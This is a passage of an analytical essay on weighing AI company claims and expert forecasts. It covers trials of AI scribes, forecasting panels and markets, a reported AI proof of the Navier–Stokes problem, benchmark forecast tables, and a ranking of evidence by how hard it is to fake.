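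In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX, a rival called Nabla, or no AI. Both programs listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the group without AI, while DAX made no clear difference. Doctors with either program reported somewhat less burnout, so a survey that asked only how they felt would have made the two look much alike.

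Longer-term results can also differ from early ones. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. It covers the weaker chatbots of 2023 and 2024. In the Swedish screening trial, the good early result held up. The team reported in 2026 that about 12% fewer women in the AI group had developed cancers between screenings. The difference could be due to chance, but it counts against the worry that AI was missing dangerous tumours.

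The newest models have had similar tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its own index of AI capabilities. A model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee time, so the result doesn't settle whether Epoch AI should buy one.

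### How company claims enter forecasts

A forecaster often can't test the system she is forecasting because it doesn't exist yet. She has to rely on trends and on what other people say, including people at AI companies.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. He expected a solution within 12 to 18 months. Newspapers repeated the claim, and in June *El País* identified the problem as one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

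The claim then reached an expert survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from several hundred experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2030. Experts with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts generally ignored him or dismissed corporate pronouncements.

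In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, called the claim the biggest factor in his own estimate of 40%. He said he was really forecasting whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not".

The claim also reached prediction markets. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* linked to the newspaper reports in its description, and traders put the chance at 22% in December 2025 and 13% in March 2026. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although the question had only 17 forecasters and required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

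On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Hassabis was about two months too early and named the wrong company. The prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so the proof comes too late for the panel's 2027 question but in time for the 2030 one. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, and lower scores are better. If the answer for 2030 is yes, Mayland will score 0.36, the median expert will score 0.64, and the forecasters who dismissed the claim because a company had made it will do worst.

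Company data can have a larger effect when used in a mathematical model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model whose inputs include the factor by which AI already speeds up coding. METR's trials suggested a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's survey of its own staff gave an average of 4. The forecaster settled on 2. The model assumes that the gain (the factor minus one) doubles every five months, so using Anthropic's figure instead of METR's would move the forecast for the same milestones roughly 20 to 31 months earlier.

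Forecasts also use investors' figures. A survey of predictions for 2025 gave participants a starting figure for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, none of which published regular accounts. The OpenAI portion was four months old, so anyone who extrapolated from it started too low.

### Testing the advice to discount hype

People who worry about promotion often recommend assuming that AI will progress more slowly than enthusiasts say. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that gives some idea of how well such caution would have worked. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to AI results that later occurred.

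| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are partly one surprise. But other forecasters made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and still did so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved their forecasts.

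The tournament's participants, who underestimated progress in AI, overestimated progress in carbon capture. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A rule that lowered every forecast of technical progress would have made their carbon capture forecasts more accurate and their AI forecasts less accurate.

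LEAP's forecasters have since made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so its true success rate could be from about 15% to 58%.

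In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

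Enthusiasts did better, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. A sceptic might discount forecasts from such a group, so the last column below shows each of their median forecasts reduced by a fifth.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast cut by 20% |
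|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 70.4% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 49.6% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 48% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 32% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | $12.8bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

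The cut would have made six of the seven forecasts worse. Even the SWE-bench forecast, which was too high, would have been further from the actual result. One participant, who scores her own predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She explains in the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that one of her forecasts for that year already looked too cautious by March.

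A sceptical reading of AI capabilities can quickly go out of date. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects such as 3D models, videos and data analysis, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* called this a "reality check", which was fair at the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 that November.

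Some of the rise up to July came from changes in the testing. The July agents had a second AI program that criticised their drafts and sent them back for improvement, and the spending limit per project was $150 for Claude Fable 5 but $50 for other models. But a customer could use the same methods, so the gain was real for anyone willing to pay.

Forecasters had already noticed the trend by early 2026. In February, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave about a one-in-three chance that the best score would reach 40% by the end of the year. They were better prepared for what happened than someone who still had the 2.5% figure in mind. That person would also have had little reason to run a new trial.

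None of this proves that AI executives forecast well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, some of whom predict human-level AI by dates between 2026 and 2029. Those predictions may yet fail, and executives have been badly wrong before. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company's first paid robotaxi rides began in June 2025, with a human monitor in the car.

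### Why a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false

If a company would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim should neither raise nor lower a forecaster's estimate that it is true. A forecaster who drops from 20% to 10% on hearing it is assuming that the company is more than twice as likely to make the claim when it is false. That is occasionally reasonable, for instance when the company offered only a press release but could easily have published a proof if the result were real.

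The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI models now forecast about as well as its superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, while the models have kept improving. Good Judgment has a motive to object because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but anyone can check the date of the human scores, and Good Judgment is right about it. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

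Applying the same discount to every company claim doesn't work because the size of the errors varies widely. Presto's drive-through figure was wrong by at least 95 percentage points. Workado's was wrong by 45 points on AI-written text and by 24 on a mixture of human and AI writing. OpenAI's claim of an Olympiad medal was accurate, but a discount large enough for Presto would have led a forecaster to dismiss it. OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath was too high for the model customers first received but right for one released a few months later.

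Companies also sometimes have reasons to understate what their systems can do. Some of the 2025 forecasters expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests because those scores could attract regulators. Epoch AI suggests that this is one reason they predicted 62% on Cybench when the result was 82%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. These results suggest that a forecaster can start with the trend in independent measurements and compare her estimate with the median of other forecasts. She can then adjust for a company's claim based on how accurate the company's similar claims have been.

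It also helps to separate what a system can do from how soon people will use it. Mayland gave more weight than most to Hassabis's claim about mathematics, but he expected self-driving cars to provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thought regulation and manufacturing would slow their adoption even if the technology worked.

### What each kind of evidence would cost to fake

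A claim deserves more weight when the evidence for it would be hard to fake. The table lists kinds of evidence roughly from hardest to easiest to fake.

| Evidence | How someone could produce a false result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Find a flaw in the checking program, or prove a different statement from the one advertised | The cost, the failed attempts, and whether customers can use the system |
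| Independent evaluation | Corrupt or mislead the evaluator | Whether the test resembles the buyer's work |
| Test on private tasks | Learn the tasks in advance | Rare failures, if there are few tasks |
| Score reported by the seller | Choose a favourable test, setting or version | How many other scores the seller left out |
| Demonstration | Run the system until it succeeds | The success rate |
| Endorsement | Pay a fee | Almost everything about performance |

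The order ranks evidence by how hard it is to fake, not by how relevant it is. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is about as strong as evidence can be that AI solved that problem, but it came from a model that the public could not use, and it doesn't show how well AI processes invoices. A buyer who wants invoices processed learns more by testing a tool on 30 of her own.

Private test tasks lose some of their value with use, because the seller's computers receive every task the buyer runs. The buyer should check whether the contract lets the seller train on those tasks, and should replace some of them for each trial. The buyer's own staff can also bias a trial if the manager who argued for the purchase grades the results.

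Independent evaluators need money and access, and both can come from interested parties. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free access and usage credits that they provided. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the Remote Labor Index comes from the Center and Scale AI. The Center campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Scale AI sells data to AI companies and sold a 49% stake to Meta in 2025. The LEAP panel's funders include Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI.

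These ties are a reason to examine an evaluator's methods, just as a sponsor's payment is a reason to examine a review. Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of industry experts and those of academics, economists and policy specialists, which suggests that employers' interests don't dominate the panel's predictions. A result is more convincing when the evaluator publishes the tasks and failures, or when a group with different funders repeats the test and gets a similar answer.
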